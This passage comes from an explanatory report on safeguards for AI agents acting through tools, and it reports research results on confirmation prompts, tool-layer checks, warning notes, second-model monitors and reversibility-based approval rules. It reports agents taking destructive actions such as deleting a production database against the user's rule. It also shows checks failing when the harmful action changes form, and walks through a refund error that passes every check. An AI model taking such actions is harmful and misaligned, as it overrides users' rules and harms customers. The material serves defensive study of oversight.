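With confirmation, no model caused any harm, but with 27 sessions per model, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 12%. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the simulated user read every request and never got tired, so the result is a best case for confirmation.

Only GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation than without. Wang and colleagues suggest that it waited for an answer or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation, but the two columns cover different sets of incidents, so confirmation may not be the reason.

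The low harm rates with tool-layer checks depend on the check matching the situation. When the team changed the form of the harmful action but kept the same check, the harm rate rose to between 10% and 43%.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent information instead of blocking it. They took the incidents each model repeated most often, where it caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output.

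| Note after each tool output | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 83% to 98% |

In the Replit replication, the full note given to the agent stated that running the tests would delete the production database. Repeating the user's rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the task made little difference if the agent had to find it (67% to 100% harm), but reduced harm much more if it was named in the task (17% to 60%).

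These warnings address only the third cause, and somebody has to know the hazard in advance, as the researchers did.

### What the checks cost, and an error that passes them all

Path comparisons and row counts need no attention from the user once they are in place, but a developer has to build them and supply the right list or number for each task. A second model uses some extra computing and sometimes blocks a harmless call. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, it would block about 0.7 harmless calls in a session of 180, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

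People catch less as the number of approval requests grows, and asking about effects instead of commands reduces that number. In a test with 112 simple file tasks, Zhong and colleagues counted 0.4 requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 with Claude Code alone, with nearly the same success rate. Waghmare and Sufi compared a rule based on how reversible an action is with one that only distinguishes reading from writing. The reversibility rule stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 successful attacks, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, and added only nine requests in 1,209 harmless runs. Because the 29 cases were attacks, the result is only weak evidence about slips.

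Some errors pass all of these checks. Suppose two customers are each due a $40 refund, and the ticket is for `acct_7H9j3`, but the agent pays `acct_7H9j2`. Both accounts are on the allowlist, and the agent's credentials cover both. The dry run prints a normal refund, and exactly one row changes. The person who approves the refund sees a plausible account number, and the second model was not given the lookup result. By the time the customer who should have been paid complains, the other customer may have spent the money.

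To catch a wrong account number in a refund, the software needs another source for the right one. It could take the account number from the order that the ticket refers to and compare it with the agent's. If the ticket refers to the wrong order, the two numbers will match and the refund will still go to the wrong person.
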